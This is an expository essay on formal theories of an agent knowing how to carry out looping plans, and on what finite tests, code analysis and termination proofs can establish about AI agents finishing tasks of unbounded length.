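Many planning programs for agents with incomplete information search a finite space of things the agent might know, in the spirit of the consistency account. Sardina and colleagues don't object to this as a way of building a planner, only to using it as a definition of knowing how.

### Fixing the environment

The consistency account goes wrong by judging different steps of the endless path against different trees. The tree may still be standing after the first chop because it might need two, and after the second because it might need three. Each step is possible for some tree, but no single tree makes every step possible. The agent faces the same tree throughout, even though it does not know which tree it is.

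Sardina and colleagues therefore fix the environment before following the plan. An environment settles everything the agent does not know, including the number of chops, and so determines the result of every look. On this fixed-environment account, the agent knows how to finish in a given environment if, when it follows the plan there, it always knows the next action and after finitely many steps knows that it has finished. It knows how to execute the plan if this is true in every environment compatible with its knowledge.

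It gives the right answer for the tree (Proposition 4). In any given environment, the tree needs some number $k$ of chops. The agent finds the tree standing $k-1$ times and then finds it down, after $2k$ steps in all. It then knows that it has finished, so it knows how to finish from there. It also knew how one step earlier, because the only result that this environment allows leads to that point. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start. This holds for any positive $k$, so the agent knows how to fell the tree.

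The fixed-environment account is strictly more general than the consistency account (Theorem 5). Any agent that knows how on the consistency account also knows how on the fixed-environment account, but the tree is a counterexample to the converse.

The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers, as it does between bounded tasks and tasks of unbounded length. Write $F(\pi,M,n)$ for "by following plan $\pi$ in environment $M$, the agent reaches the goal within $n$ steps and always knows what to do next". With only two possible results per action, the consistency account requires one limit for all environments:

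$$\exists\pi\,\exists n\,\forall M\; F(\pi,M,n)$$

The fixed-environment account lets the limit depend on the environment:

$$\exists\pi\,\forall M\,\exists n\; F(\pi,M,n)$$

In the formula, the plan must still come before the environment, as it did for Wang's doctor. Lespérance and colleagues imagine an agent that knows one of two doors hides a treasure and the other a monster. "Go through the door that leads to the treasure" would achieve the goal, but the agent cannot carry it out because it does not know which door that is. If the plan could vary with the environment, an agent that could only guess would count as knowing how to get the treasure. In an extended version of their paper, Sardina and colleagues rule this out by requiring a single plan, with no choices left open, that works in every environment. The agent has such a plan if it can look through a window in one of the doors.

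The fixed-environment account doesn't limit how long the work may take, so an agent can know how to fell a tree that needs a trillion chops, even though it would wear out long before finishing. Whether the agent can finish within a fixed number of steps is a different question, and the consistency account gives the right answer to it. If the limit is 40 steps, the agent's plan is guaranteed to work only if the agent knows that the tree needs at most 20 chops.

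### Earlier definitions of ability

Formal work on this problem goes back at least to Moore's *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), which argued that carrying out an action requires knowing which action it is. An agent may know that dialing the combination will open a safe but be unable to open it because it does not know which numbers to dial. For a longer plan, the agent needs to know at the outset only what to do first and that it will know what to do at each later step.

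Moore's definition of ability refers to itself. An agent can achieve a goal by carrying out a plan if it knows which action the plan describes and that this action would bring about the goal, or if it knows a first step after which it can achieve the goal by carrying out the rest. This self-reference causes difficulties when plans contain loops, which Moore allowed. Lespérance and colleagues illustrate the difficulties with a simplified rule, under which an agent can achieve a goal exactly when it already knows that the goal holds or knows of an action after which it will be able to achieve the goal.

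Lespérance and colleagues prove that the rule is true of ability as they define it, assuming for simplicity that every action is always possible. But the rule does not work as a definition, because it would also hold if every agent could achieve every goal. Any action would then lead to a situation in which the agent could achieve the goal. Choosing the smallest set of abilities that satisfies the rule, as the consistency account does, removes these spurious abilities but also removes the ability to fell the tree.

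Their own definition uses strategies, which assign an action to every situation, and does not refer to itself. An agent can achieve a goal if there is a strategy that it knows will lead to a situation where it knows the goal holds, and if it will always know the next action on the way. For the tree, the strategy is to alternate between looking and chopping. As far as they knew, this was the first account shown to give the right answers about both ability and inability when the number of repetitions has no limit.

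They also tried defining ability as being able to achieve the goal in at most $k$ steps, for some $k$. This definition fails for the tree, they explain, because the agent knows that some number of chops is enough, but there is no specific $k$ that it knows to be enough. Similarly, someone can know that a friend lives on a street without knowing in which house.

Ernest Davis had developed a very similar theory of executing plans in 1994. Lespérance and colleagues thought it appeared to handle loops properly, but noted that Davis gave no examples. Other researchers deliberately limited the number of steps. In *Know-How* (1994), for example, Singh defined ability using branching diagrams of finite depth, because an agent that can achieve something should achieve it in finite time. Singh's reason is sound, but it does not justify a limit on depth, because every tree in the example falls in finite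 time. Sardina and colleagues explained why the earlier definitions failed and showed how far the failure extends.

Lespérance and colleagues also describe a plan that suits any goal, in which the agent keeps choosing and doing actions until it knows that the goal holds. They prove that an agent that thinks ahead before choosing knows how to execute this plan exactly when it can achieve the goal. For an agent that picks actions arbitrarily, the plan would have to work whatever it picked. Telling a coding agent to keep working until all the tests pass is close to giving it this plan. The instruction doesn't specify which actions to take, so whether the agent can do the job depends entirely on the ones it chooses.

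### Trial and error, and the assumption that it works

Researchers in automated planning study a similar problem in which the uncertainty is about what an action will do, rather than about a hidden number. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan. A weak plan has a chance of reaching the goal, while a strong plan always reaches it. A strong cyclic plan proceeds by trial and error. It can still finish from every point in every run, and every run that finishes has reached the goal. Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999) had already formally defined strong cyclic plans in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*.

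Suppose a planner describes the tree as either standing or down, and chopping as an action that may or may not bring down a standing tree. Chopping once is then a weak plan. There is no strong plan, because the tree may still be standing after any number of chops. "Chop until the tree is down" is a strong cyclic plan.

But this description also allows the agent to chop forever without effect. To conclude that the agent will succeed, we need a further assumption, called fairness, that every possible outcome of an action eventually occurs if the agent keeps repeating it. De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina (2010), in *Generalized Planning with Loops under Strong Fairness Constraints*, point out that work on strong cyclic plans makes this assumption implicitly and for all actions alike. They propose stating it explicitly for particular outcomes of particular actions. For the tree, they write:

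$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{chop}\;\rightarrow\;\Box\Diamond\,\text{down}$$

Here $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually", so $\Box\Diamond$ means "infinitely often". The formula therefore excludes any run in which the agent chops forever and the tree never comes down. The other outcome needs no matching formula, because a tree that is down stays down.

Their comparison of two slot machines shows how much depends on the assumption. One is mechanical and fair, while the other is electronic and may have a bug that makes it lose forever. A planner would describe both as machines on which each play may win or lose. Yet even with unlimited money, "play until you win" is certain to succeed only on the mechanical one. If the electronic one has the bug, no plan is certain to succeed on it.

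Fairness can also apply to one outcome of an action and not to another. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a production line on which parts arrive dusty and greasy. Enough sprays of air always remove the dust, and enough sprays of solvent always remove the grease. Air can also remove the grease, but it might never do so. A plan that sprays air until the dust is gone and then solvent until the grease is gone will always work. A plan that only sprays air might go on forever, even though any spray could remove the grease.

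A coding agent's retries differ in the same way, though they all look like "try, check, try again" in a transcript. Retrying a download that failed because the network was busy will probably work sooner or later, but if an edit failed because the agent misunderstood the program, making the same kind of edit again may never work.

People often justify fairness by appeal to probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. With $p=0.1$, it is below 1% after 44 attempts. But this argument needs more than some chance of success each time. Suppose that the task gets harder with every failure, so that the first attempt succeeds with probability $1/4$, the second with probability $1/9$, the third with probability $1/16$, and so on. The chance of never succeeding is then

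$$\prod_{i=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{i^2}\right)=\frac12$$

Every attempt could succeed, and yet half of all runs go on forever.

When an agent can slip both in editing a file and in correcting its edits, its plan has the same form as the plan for felling the tree: "while the file is wrong, edit it, then check it". On the fixed-environment account, the agent can know how to fix the file, provided it knows that its slips will end and that none will do irreversible damage.

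### What transcripts leave open

None of these papers is about testing AI agents, so what follows for evaluation is a matter of inference.

Evaluators who rely only on transcripts are in much the same position as people who apply the consistency account. Suppose an agent has made 200 repairs to a program and the tests still fail. The program may need 201 repairs, or the agent may never finish it. Letting the agent continue to 2,000 repairs may settle the matter if the tests pass, but if they still fail, both possibilities remain. Successful runs on other programs do not rule out that the agent will never finish the next one.

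Sardina and colleagues respond to an objection from the theory of concurrent programs, where some results imply that an observer cannot distinguish a process that does $a$ some finite number of times and then does $b$ from one that might also do $a$ forever. They reply that this is no problem for their account because they assume that agents can reason about all the ways an execution could go. That reply works for an agent that knows it is chopping wood, but it does not help an evaluator who has watched the chopping and has no other information about the tree.

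The guarantee that the plan works therefore comes from knowing that the tree must fall, and running the plan does not provide that knowledge. For program repair, it would be enough to know that a program has finitely many faults and that every round reduces their number. An evaluator might have good reasons to believe this about some class of programs, perhaps from studying how their parts depend on one another. A certificate covering programs of every length would have to state this belief as an assumption or include a proof of it.

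Knowledge about the tree is not enough, because the formal accounts also assume that the agent follows the plan. Nobody can read a language model's plan the way they can read the tree-felling loop. Even if every tree must eventually fall, the agent might stop before a long job is done, like the agent that gives up after 1,000 steps.

Putting the loop in ordinary software, as Claude Code's /goal command does, removes part of this problem, because an evaluator can check the loop by reading the code instead of testing longer and longer runs. But the evaluator can't tell from the code how often the model that judges whether the goal has been met will be wrong after thousands of turns, or whether another turn will bring the agent closer to finishing.

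An agent can know how to do something even when an outsider cannot know that it does. For example, a woodcutter may know that a tree is wood while an evaluator, who sees the same chops and the same results, suspects that it is steel. The woodcutter knows how to fell the tree, but the evaluator cannot certify that the woodcutter will succeed. Failure to certify an ability is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks it.

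The outsider may also know more than the agent. Lespérance and colleagues describe one agent that works out a plan, makes sure a second agent can carry it out, and hands it over. The second agent does not need to know that the plan will succeed, since it can trust the first. They also give an example of a program that checks whether a condition holds and waits forever if it does not. If the condition holds, the agent can execute the program to the end, but it cannot know that the program will end until it checks. So an agent that can finish a task may honestly answer "I don't know" when an evaluator asks whether it can.

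## What finitely many observations can prove or refute

Suppose an evaluator knows nothing about an agent except what it does in tests. The evaluator can give the agent tasks, count its steps and see when it finishes. To leave chance aside for now, suppose also that the agent is deterministic, so it always does the same thing when given the same task, and that the evaluator never mistakes a failure for a success. The record then consists of finitely many runs, each watched for finitely many steps.

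Formal learning theory studies which questions an inquirer can answer from observations like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a claim verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite set of observations proves it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite set disproves it. Observations prove a claim when they rule out every alternative the inquirer considers possible. Our evaluator assumes nothing about the agent, so any pattern of finishing times is possible, including never finishing. We can therefore show that a record does not prove a claim by describing an agent that would produce the same record but for which the claim is false.

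### Four claims about one agent

As before, $D(t,n)$ means that the agent finishes task $t$ within $n$ steps. Let $d(t)$ be a deadline, which may be later for longer tasks.

| Claim | In symbols | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes this task | $\exists n\,D(t,n)$ | Yes | No |
| It finishes each of these $m$ tasks | $\forall i\le m\;\exists n\,D(t_i,n)$ | Yes | No |
| It finishes every task by its deadline | $\forall t\,D(t,d(t))$ | No | Yes |
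| It finishes every task eventually | $\forall t\,\exists n\,D(t,n)$ | No | No |

An evaluator can prove that an agent finishes a particular task by watching it finish. If the agent completes a repair at step 700, it will do so every time, because it is deterministic. But if it is still working after 10,000 steps, the record fits both an agent that finishes at step 10,001 and one that never finishes. The same problem arises however long the evaluator waits, so no record can refute the claim that the agent finishes. With a deadline of 10,000 steps, the evaluator would know by step 10,000 whether the agent had succeeded.

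The same is true of a list of 40 programs. If the agent can repair all of them, the evaluator has proof when the slowest repair ends. If it cannot repair one of them, the evaluator can wait forever without learning whether that repair is impossible or just slow.

A single failure can refute the claim that the agent repairs every program with $k$ faults within $10k$ steps, such as a program with 12 faults that still fails its tests after 120 steps. No finite record can verify the claim, because the programs in it have at most some number $N$ of faults. A perfect record is consistent with an agent that always meets the deadline, but also with one that behaves identically on programs with up to $N$ faults and does nothing on programs with more.

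That second agent also shows that a perfect record does not prove that an agent eventually finishes every task. A bad record does not disprove it either, because ten runs that were unfinished when the evaluator stopped watching could have come from an agent that would have finished each one a step later and that finishes every other task too. The same difficulty arose with the tree that might be made of steel.

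These verdicts are about proof, so an evaluator can still grow more confident with each success. Proof becomes possible if there are good reasons to rule out agents like the ones above.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who prove that programs work correctly use a closely related distinction. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has stopped repeats its last state forever, and a property as a set of executions. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$, and $\alpha\beta$ for $\alpha$ followed by $\beta$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$,

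$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\,\forall\beta\;\;\sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

In words, whenever an execution violates the property, there is a point after which no continuation could put things right. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall\alpha\,\exists\beta\;\;\alpha\beta\in P$$

where $\alpha$ is any finite beginning. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property.

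Safety properties are exactly those that a finite observation can refute. Finishing a task by a deadline is a safety property, and finishing it eventually is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider show that the only property of both kinds is the one that every execution has, so no finite observation can refute a liveness claim that excludes at least one execution.

Some liveness claims are not verifiable either. Alpern and Schneider's examples include starvation freedom, which requires that a process make progress infinitely often. Similarly, an agent that looks after a website might have to ensure that the site always comes back after an outage. Finitely many observations can't refute that claim, because a site that is down may still come back, or verify it, because the next outage may be permanent.

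Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In program repair, for example, the claim "the agent stops with all tests passing" combines "it never stops while a test fails" with "it stops". A single premature stop refutes the safety part, but no finite record can refute the liveness part. One proves safety by showing that some condition holds throughout the execution, and liveness typically by finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of chops a tree still needs.

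### Getting the right answer without knowing it

The philosopher Kevin Kelly and other learning theorists also study a standard weaker than proof. A method decides a question in the limit if, whatever the observations are, it eventually gives the right answer and never changes it. The inquirer may never know that the method has reached its final answer.

An evaluator can decide in the limit whether an agent meets every deadline by answering "yes" until the agent misses one and "no" from then on. Some claims that are neither verifiable nor refutable can also be decided in the limit. Suppose we know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of observed swans fits both possibilities. But an observer who switches answers whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other color eventually settles on the right answer, because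 there are only finitely many exceptions.

Kelly proved that a question has a method of this kind exactly when each possible answer is equivalent to a finite or countably infinite list of refutable claims joined by "or". An example of such a list is "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three are", and so on. "The agent finishes every task eventually" is not equivalent to any such list, and a direct argument shows why no method can work for it.

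Suppose an evaluator orders the tasks and, in round $s$, runs the first $s$ tasks for $s$ steps each, so that every task gets more and more time. No method that reads the growing record can settle on "yes" exactly when the agent finishes every task. For any given method, consider an agent that finishes tasks promptly except for one, which it leaves unfinished for as long as the method answers "yes". If the method answers "yes" forever, it is wrong, because that task is never finished. If it ever answers anything else, the agent finishes the task and stalls on a new one. If this repeats forever, the agent finishes every task, but the method never settles on "yes". The agent does not need to know about the method, because its finishing times only have to follow this pattern, and the evaluator has not ruled out any pattern.

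The evaluator can do better with the claim that the agent fails at least one task. One method is to keep naming the first unfinished task on the list. If some task never finishes, the evaluator will eventually settle on the earliest such task. If every task finishes, the task they name keeps changing.

The claim that one fixed number of steps is enough for every task is stronger, but it is easier to confirm in the limit. The evaluator names the smallest number of steps that the runs so far have not ruled out. If some fixed number is enough for every task, the named number eventually stops rising. So a method exists that settles on "yes" for exactly those agents that finish every task within the same fixed number of steps, but no method does so for exactly those agents that finish every task.

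### Agents that act by chance

Real agents behave differently from run to run, so no record of their runs strictly rules anything out. An agent that succeeds half the time could succeed 100 times in a row. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) extends the theory to such cases by replacing proof with a limit on the chance of error. A claim is verifiable in chance if, for every error rate $\alpha>0$, there is a series of tests on larger and larger samples that meets two conditions. If the claim is false, each test has at most an $\alpha$ chance of concluding that it is true. If the claim is true, the chance of concluding that it is true approaches 1 as the sample grows.

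They prove that the claims verifiable in this sense are exactly the open ones. Roughly, a claim is open if, whenever it is true of an agent, it is also true of every agent whose probabilities are close enough. "The coin lands heads exactly half the time" is not open, because it is false of a coin with a bias of 0.5001. This claim is refutable but not verifiable. The same holds for "the agent always meets this deadline", since an agent that misses it once in a billion runs is very close to one that never does. "The agent meets this deadline in more than 90% of runs" is verifiable.

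Their proof includes a test for claims of this last kind. After $n$ runs, the evaluator concludes that the success rate is above $b$ if the observed rate is at least $b+t_n$, where

$$t_n=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\alpha}}$$

For $b=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this requires 994 successes in 1,000 runs, or 9,332 in 10,000. A hundred runs are not enough even if they all succeed. The test is this strict because it keeps the total chance of error below 5% even if the evaluator checks the result after every run. The test assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent's success rate stays constant.

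The theorem also covers claims without a deadline. "More than 90% of runs finish eventually" is verifiable because, if it is true, more than 90% finish by some particular step, and tests with later and later cut-offs will reach that step. It is not refutable, since the unfinished runs might all finish later. "A run finishes with probability 1" is neither verifiable nor refutable. Allowing for chance therefore leaves the pattern in the table mostly unchanged.

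### Whether reading the code would help

An evaluator who can read an agent's code can analyze it as well as watch the agent run, but no general method can work out from a program's code what the program will do. The best-known result of this kind is that no procedure solves the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof. Suppose that some procedure solves the problem. Then we could write a program $q$ that takes any program $p$ as input and uses the procedure to find out whether $p$ would stop when run on its own code. If $p$ would stop, $q$ loops forever; otherwise, $q$ stops. When run on its own code, $q$ therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists.

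Finishing one task is like a program stopping on one input, and finishing every task is like stopping on every input. The second is harder to decide, because even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide it for all programs. Hamkins and Nenu point out that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which is usually credited with the halting problem, was mainly about a question of this harder kind. Turing asked whether a program will keep printing digits forever, which means that for every $n$ there is a step by which it has printed $n$ digits. The claim that for every task some number of steps is enough to finish it has the same form. One of Hamkins and Nenu's examples is a program that prints another digit whenever it finds another pair of primes that differ by 2. The program would be short and easy to read, but deciding whether it prints forever requires knowing whether there are infinitely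 many such pairs.

In 1951 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the difficulty extends to every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. The ability to repair programs is one example. For any program $a$ and input $i$, we can build an agent that first runs $a$ on $i$, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like an agent that can repair programs. The new agent can repair programs if and only if $a$ stops on $i$. Any method for telling from the code whether an agent can repair programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

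Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, asked how much a program's code adds to a complete description of its behavior. In a wide range of cases, the only extra information a general method can use is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program with that behavior. Such a bound can matter for programs known to answer every input. Only finitely many of these programs are shorter than a given length, so there is some input N by which every one of them that ever gives an answer other than 0 has done so. A program that meets the bound and answers 0 on every input up to N will therefore always answer 0. No procedure can compute such an N for every length, because it could also be used to solve the halting problem.

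These theorems are about methods that must work for every program. They do not rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the proof by induction that the simplified repair loop always finishes. In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko argue that useful tools become possible if they may answer "unknown" when they can prove neither that a program stops nor that it runs forever.

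The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no computer has. With finite memory and no outside input, a deterministic program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An evaluator who can inspect the full state of the agent and everything it interacts with could therefore prove in some cases that the agent will never finish, which black-box testing cannot do. But one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states, so this is practical only when the loop is short.

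A proof that a language-model agent finishes every task would need a precise account of how its billions of parameters interact with whatever files and web pages it comes across. This requirement is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a more radical form of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defined a function called "quus":

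$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose "quus" is a function that matches addition on every sum a person has ever done but gives 5 for 68 and 57. A skeptic asks what makes it true that the person meant addition by "plus", and not quus, so that the right answer to "68 plus 57" is 125 rather than 5.

Kripke's skeptic lets us consult every fact about a person's past behavior and state of mind, and still doubts that any of them settles which rule the person was following. An evaluator has a smaller problem, because they accept that there is a fact about what the agent would do on a larger program and doubt only whether the evidence shows it.

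One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions cannot determine what they ought to answer. Simon Blackburn responded to the first objection that a glass is brittle even though someone might strike it at infinitely many times and places. Jerry Fodor compared the claim that people would add correctly if they had unlimited memory to the gas laws, which describe idealized molecules. This kind of idealization can mislead an evaluator, because an agent that would repair any program if it had unlimited memory may still, with the memory it has, fail on every program above a certain size.

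Another reply is that an adding machine's design determines which function it computes. Kripke answered that real machines break down, and that only the designer's intentions distinguish a breakdown from correct operation. His answer is somewhat persuasive for language models, because nobody designed their way of repairing programs. If an agent fails on a program with 201 faults, we can't consult a design to determine whether it made a mistake in applying a general method or reached the limit of a narrower one.

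Others appeal to simplicity or, like David Lewis, argue that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quus. Kripke thought that simplicity could help us choose between hypotheses only if there was already a fact that they were about. An evaluator can take that fact for granted, so simplicity is more useful to them. An agent that switched to answering 5 once the numbers reached 57 would need an extra rule, which is some reason to think that it won't switch. But simplicity is only weak evidence that an agent has no length limit, because a model that can read only so much text at once will fail at some length without anyone having added a rule.

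In the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein, no fact about a person makes it true that they mean addition, but we may still say they do as long as their answers agree with ours often enough. Evaluators do something similar when they credit an agent with an ability because its answers match the reference solutions. This may justify saying that the agent has the ability, but it doesn't help predict what the agent will do with a longer task.

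### More than the problem of induction

One natural objection is that this is only the problem of induction. No set of observations proves a scientific law, but engineers still certify bridges.

For claims with a deadline, the objection is right, and learning theory also offers a reason to extrapolate. It comes from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. All the green emeralds people have examined so far are also grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect the next one to be green. For an agent, the alternatives are that it meets every deadline, or that it meets them up to some task and misses them from then on. An evaluator who expects success until the first miss will change their mind at most once. An evaluator who predicts a breakdown at the 50th task may change their mind twice, first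 when the agent passes that task and again if it breaks down later. This argument does not assume that steady success is more likely than a breakdown.

Without a deadline, the same policy fails. An evaluator who believes that the agent finishes every task until a test shows otherwise will never have to change their mind, even if the agent has been stuck on one program for a year. Kelly distinguishes Hume's problem, that a claim can be true although no observation will ever verify it, from Popper's problem, that a claim can be false although no observation will ever refute it. "All ravens are black" raises only Hume's problem, because if it is false, a white raven may turn up. "The agent finishes every task eventually" raises both, because a counterexample would be a run that never ends, and nobody can observe that it never ends.

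An evaluator can avoid Popper's problem by setting a deadline for every task, but the certificate then covers speed as well as ability. An agent that needs 11 steps per fault misses a deadline of 10 per fault, even if it would eventually repair every program.

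## Finite checks that cover tasks of every length

A finite amount of checking can prove that an agent finishes tasks of every length, but only if the evaluator makes the right assumptions about the agent. Sometimes it is enough that the evaluator can read the agent's plan and has a correct description of the world. If the plan is hidden, an upper limit on the agent's memory may be enough instead.

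### Proving that a loop works

Computer scientists usually prove that a loop works by finding two things. One is an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and still true after every pass. The other is a quantity, always a whole number and never negative, that gets smaller with every pass. Write $I$ for the invariant, $V$ for the quantity and $B$ for the condition under which the loop continues. The proof then needs three facts:

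- $I$ is true at the start.
- Whenever $I$ and $B$ are true, the agent can carry out one more pass, after which $I$ is still true and $V$ is smaller.
- Whenever $I$ is true and $B$ is false, the agent has reached the goal.

For the loop that fells a tree by chopping and looking, let $B$ be "the agent believes that the tree is standing", $I$ be "the agent is right about whether the tree is standing", and $V$ be the number of chops still needed. At the start the agent knows that the tree is standing, so $I$ is true. If the tree is standing, it needs at least one more chop, so the agent can chop, which lowers $V$ by one. Looking then correctly shows the agent whether the tree is down, so $I$ remains true. When the loop ends, the agent correctly believes that the tree is down, which was the goal. The loop must end because $V$ cannot fall forever.

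Each of these facts concerns at most one pass, so a short proof can cover trees of every size. The certificate may not hold if the axe sometimes misses, because $V$ may then not fall, or if the agent sometimes misreads what it sees, because $I$ may then become false. *Reasoning about actions with loops via Hoare logic* (He and Zhao, 2016) develops formal rules of this kind for generating and verifying plans with loops.

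The falling quantity can also be a list of numbers, such as the fault counts of a program's modules, taken in a fixed order. Consider a program in which each repair removes a fault from one module and may add any number of faults to later modules, but never adds one to the same module or an earlier one. The total number of faults can rise for a long time, yet the work must end. The first module has finitely many faults and never gains any, so the agent eventually makes its last repair there. After that, the second module gains no more faults, so its repairs also end, and so on through the list. The proof depends on knowing which modules a repair can affect. An evaluator who knew only that repairs add more faults than they remove on average would have expected the work to go on forever.

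No general method can find such a proof whenever one exists. *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022) studies plans whose actions raise and lower counters by fixed amounts. Such plans can imitate any computer program, so a method that always determined whether they end would solve the halting problem. The paper's test breaks a complicated plan into simpler ones and combines the arguments that each of them ends. Passing the test proves that a plan ends, but a plan that fails may still end.

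Srivastava also describes an earlier model in which each action raises or lowers a quantity by an unknown amount, and enough consecutive decreases always bring it to zero. In this model, an algorithm called Sieve can determine whether any plan always ends. It looks at the steps that the plan might repeat forever and searches for a quantity that one step lowers and no other step raises. The plan cannot repeat that step forever, so the algorithm removes it and searches again. If no cycle is left, the plan always ends. The example of the modules follows the same reasoning, and there Sieve would first remove the step that repairs the first module.

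### Building a plan for one size and testing it on another

Guessing a looping plan is often easier than proving that it works. The planner in Levesque's *Planning with Loops* (2005) handles problems that differ in a single number, such as how many chops a tree needs. It builds a plan that works when this number is small, then tests it on a larger one. The plan "chop, look, chop, look, stop" fells a tree that needs two chops but fails when tested on one that needs ten, while a plan that repeats "chop, look" until the tree is down passes. As Srivastava recounts, Levesque thought that checking a plan up to some chosen limit could be more practical than trying to prove that it always ends.

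A plan that passes on the larger size may still fail on others. In an example from *Learning a Plan in the Limit* (Caldon and Martin, 2007), an agent must sort all the blocks in a bag into piles. After seeing a bag of 20, it might come up with a loop that puts one block on each of four piles and repeats until the bag is empty. This also works for 40 blocks. With 15, however, the bag runs out in the middle of a pass, and the agent cannot perform the next action. It then switches to five piles, which works for 15, 20 and 40. If every bag the agent sees holds a multiple of some number, a planner that keeps revising its plan this way eventually settles on one that always works. But nobody can tell from the bags seen so far that it has settled, because the next one might hold a number of blocks that breaks the plan.

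In terms of the last section, the planner finds a correct plan in the limit without ever proving it correct. To turn success on a few sizes into a proof, we need a reason that any failure at a large size would also show up at a small one.

### When a few sizes are enough

In *A Correctness Result for Reasoning about One-Dimensional Planning Problems* (2010), Hu and Levesque proved that a finite check is enough to verify a looping plan for all the infinitely many instances of what they called a one-dimensional problem. Roughly, a problem is one-dimensional if a single quantity can be any size, actions can only lower it one unit at a time, and the agent can tell only whether it has reached zero. Felling a tree is an example.

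A simplified argument shows why a finite check can be enough. Suppose the plan has $q$ positions (places in its instructions where the agent might be, including the end) and the world apart from the counter can be in any of $r$ conditions. Let $M=q\times r$. If the plan works whenever the counter starts at $M$ or less, then it works for every starting value.

To see this, suppose the plan fails for some larger values, and let $n$ be the smallest of them. Take a run that starts at $n$ and fails. Record the agent's position and the condition of the world at the start and each time the counter drops to a new value above zero.

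If the counter never drops to 1, the agent would also have failed from $n-1$, because it can't tell the two runs apart. Otherwise we have $n$ notes. Since $n$ is greater than $M$, two of the notes must be identical, say those for the values $a$ and $b$, where $a>b$, so we can cut out the part of the run between them. The remaining run starts at $n-(a-b)$ and fails in the same way. In both cases the plan fails for a value smaller than $n$, which contradicts the choice of $n$.

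The tree-felling loop has three positions (about to chop, about to look, and finished), and nothing else in the world varies, so $M=3$. If the loop fells trees that need one, two and three chops, it fells every tree. This does not contradict the earlier result that no finite record of an agent's behavior can prove this, because here the evaluator knows the plan. A plan that stops after 1,000 chops has to count them, so it needs more than 1,000 combinations of position and condition, and the tests have to include trees that need more than 1,000 chops.

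In *Generalized Planning*, Hu and De Giacomo studied how to find a plan. They proved that an algorithm can always determine whether a single plan works in all of a finite set of deterministic environments, although the memory it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They also showed that planning for a suitable finite set of environments solves the infinite one-dimensional problems.

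The restriction to one falling counter is important. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with only two counters can imitate any computer program if it can raise and lower both and test them for zero. If plans could use two such counters, no computable limit on the size of the tests would be enough for all plans, because such a limit would make it possible to decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

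Engineers who check hardware and software designs rely on a similar limit, called a completeness threshold. Suppose a design has finitely many states and an engineer wants to show that it can never reach a dangerous one. The diameter of the design is the longest of the shortest paths between its states. If no path up to that length from the starting state reaches a dangerous state, then no path of any length does, because every state the design can reach is within that distance of the start. The diameter of a large system is hard to calculate, so *Upper Bounding Diameters of State Spaces of Factored Transition Systems* (Kurz and Abdulaziz, 2026) calculates an upper limit on it by combining limits for the system's smaller parts.

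### Programs learned from examples

Proofs and examples can also be combined, so that one program generalizes from a few examples and a separate checker tries to prove the result. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF*, tested this on 47 problems. For each problem, existing software solved two to five sample cases and inferred a looping program from the solutions. This produced 182 candidate programs, and the checker then had to determine whether each one worked from every state in a possibly infinite set of permitted starting states.

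The checker replaces each loop with a summary of its effect. In the loop "while the number of remaining chops is not zero, chop", each pass lowers the number by one, so the loop stops at zero if the starting number is zero or more and runs forever if it is negative. The checker can summarize this loop as "requires a starting number of zero or more, and ends with zero". Once every loop has a summary, only a statement about adding and comparing whole numbers remains, and a standard algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true.

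Fang and colleagues' method works only for simple programs. It cannot always give an answer for programs with nested loops, branches, or actions whose effects depend on the situation. But 31 of the 47 problems, including one called Chop, had at least one program simple enough to check, and each check took less than a second.

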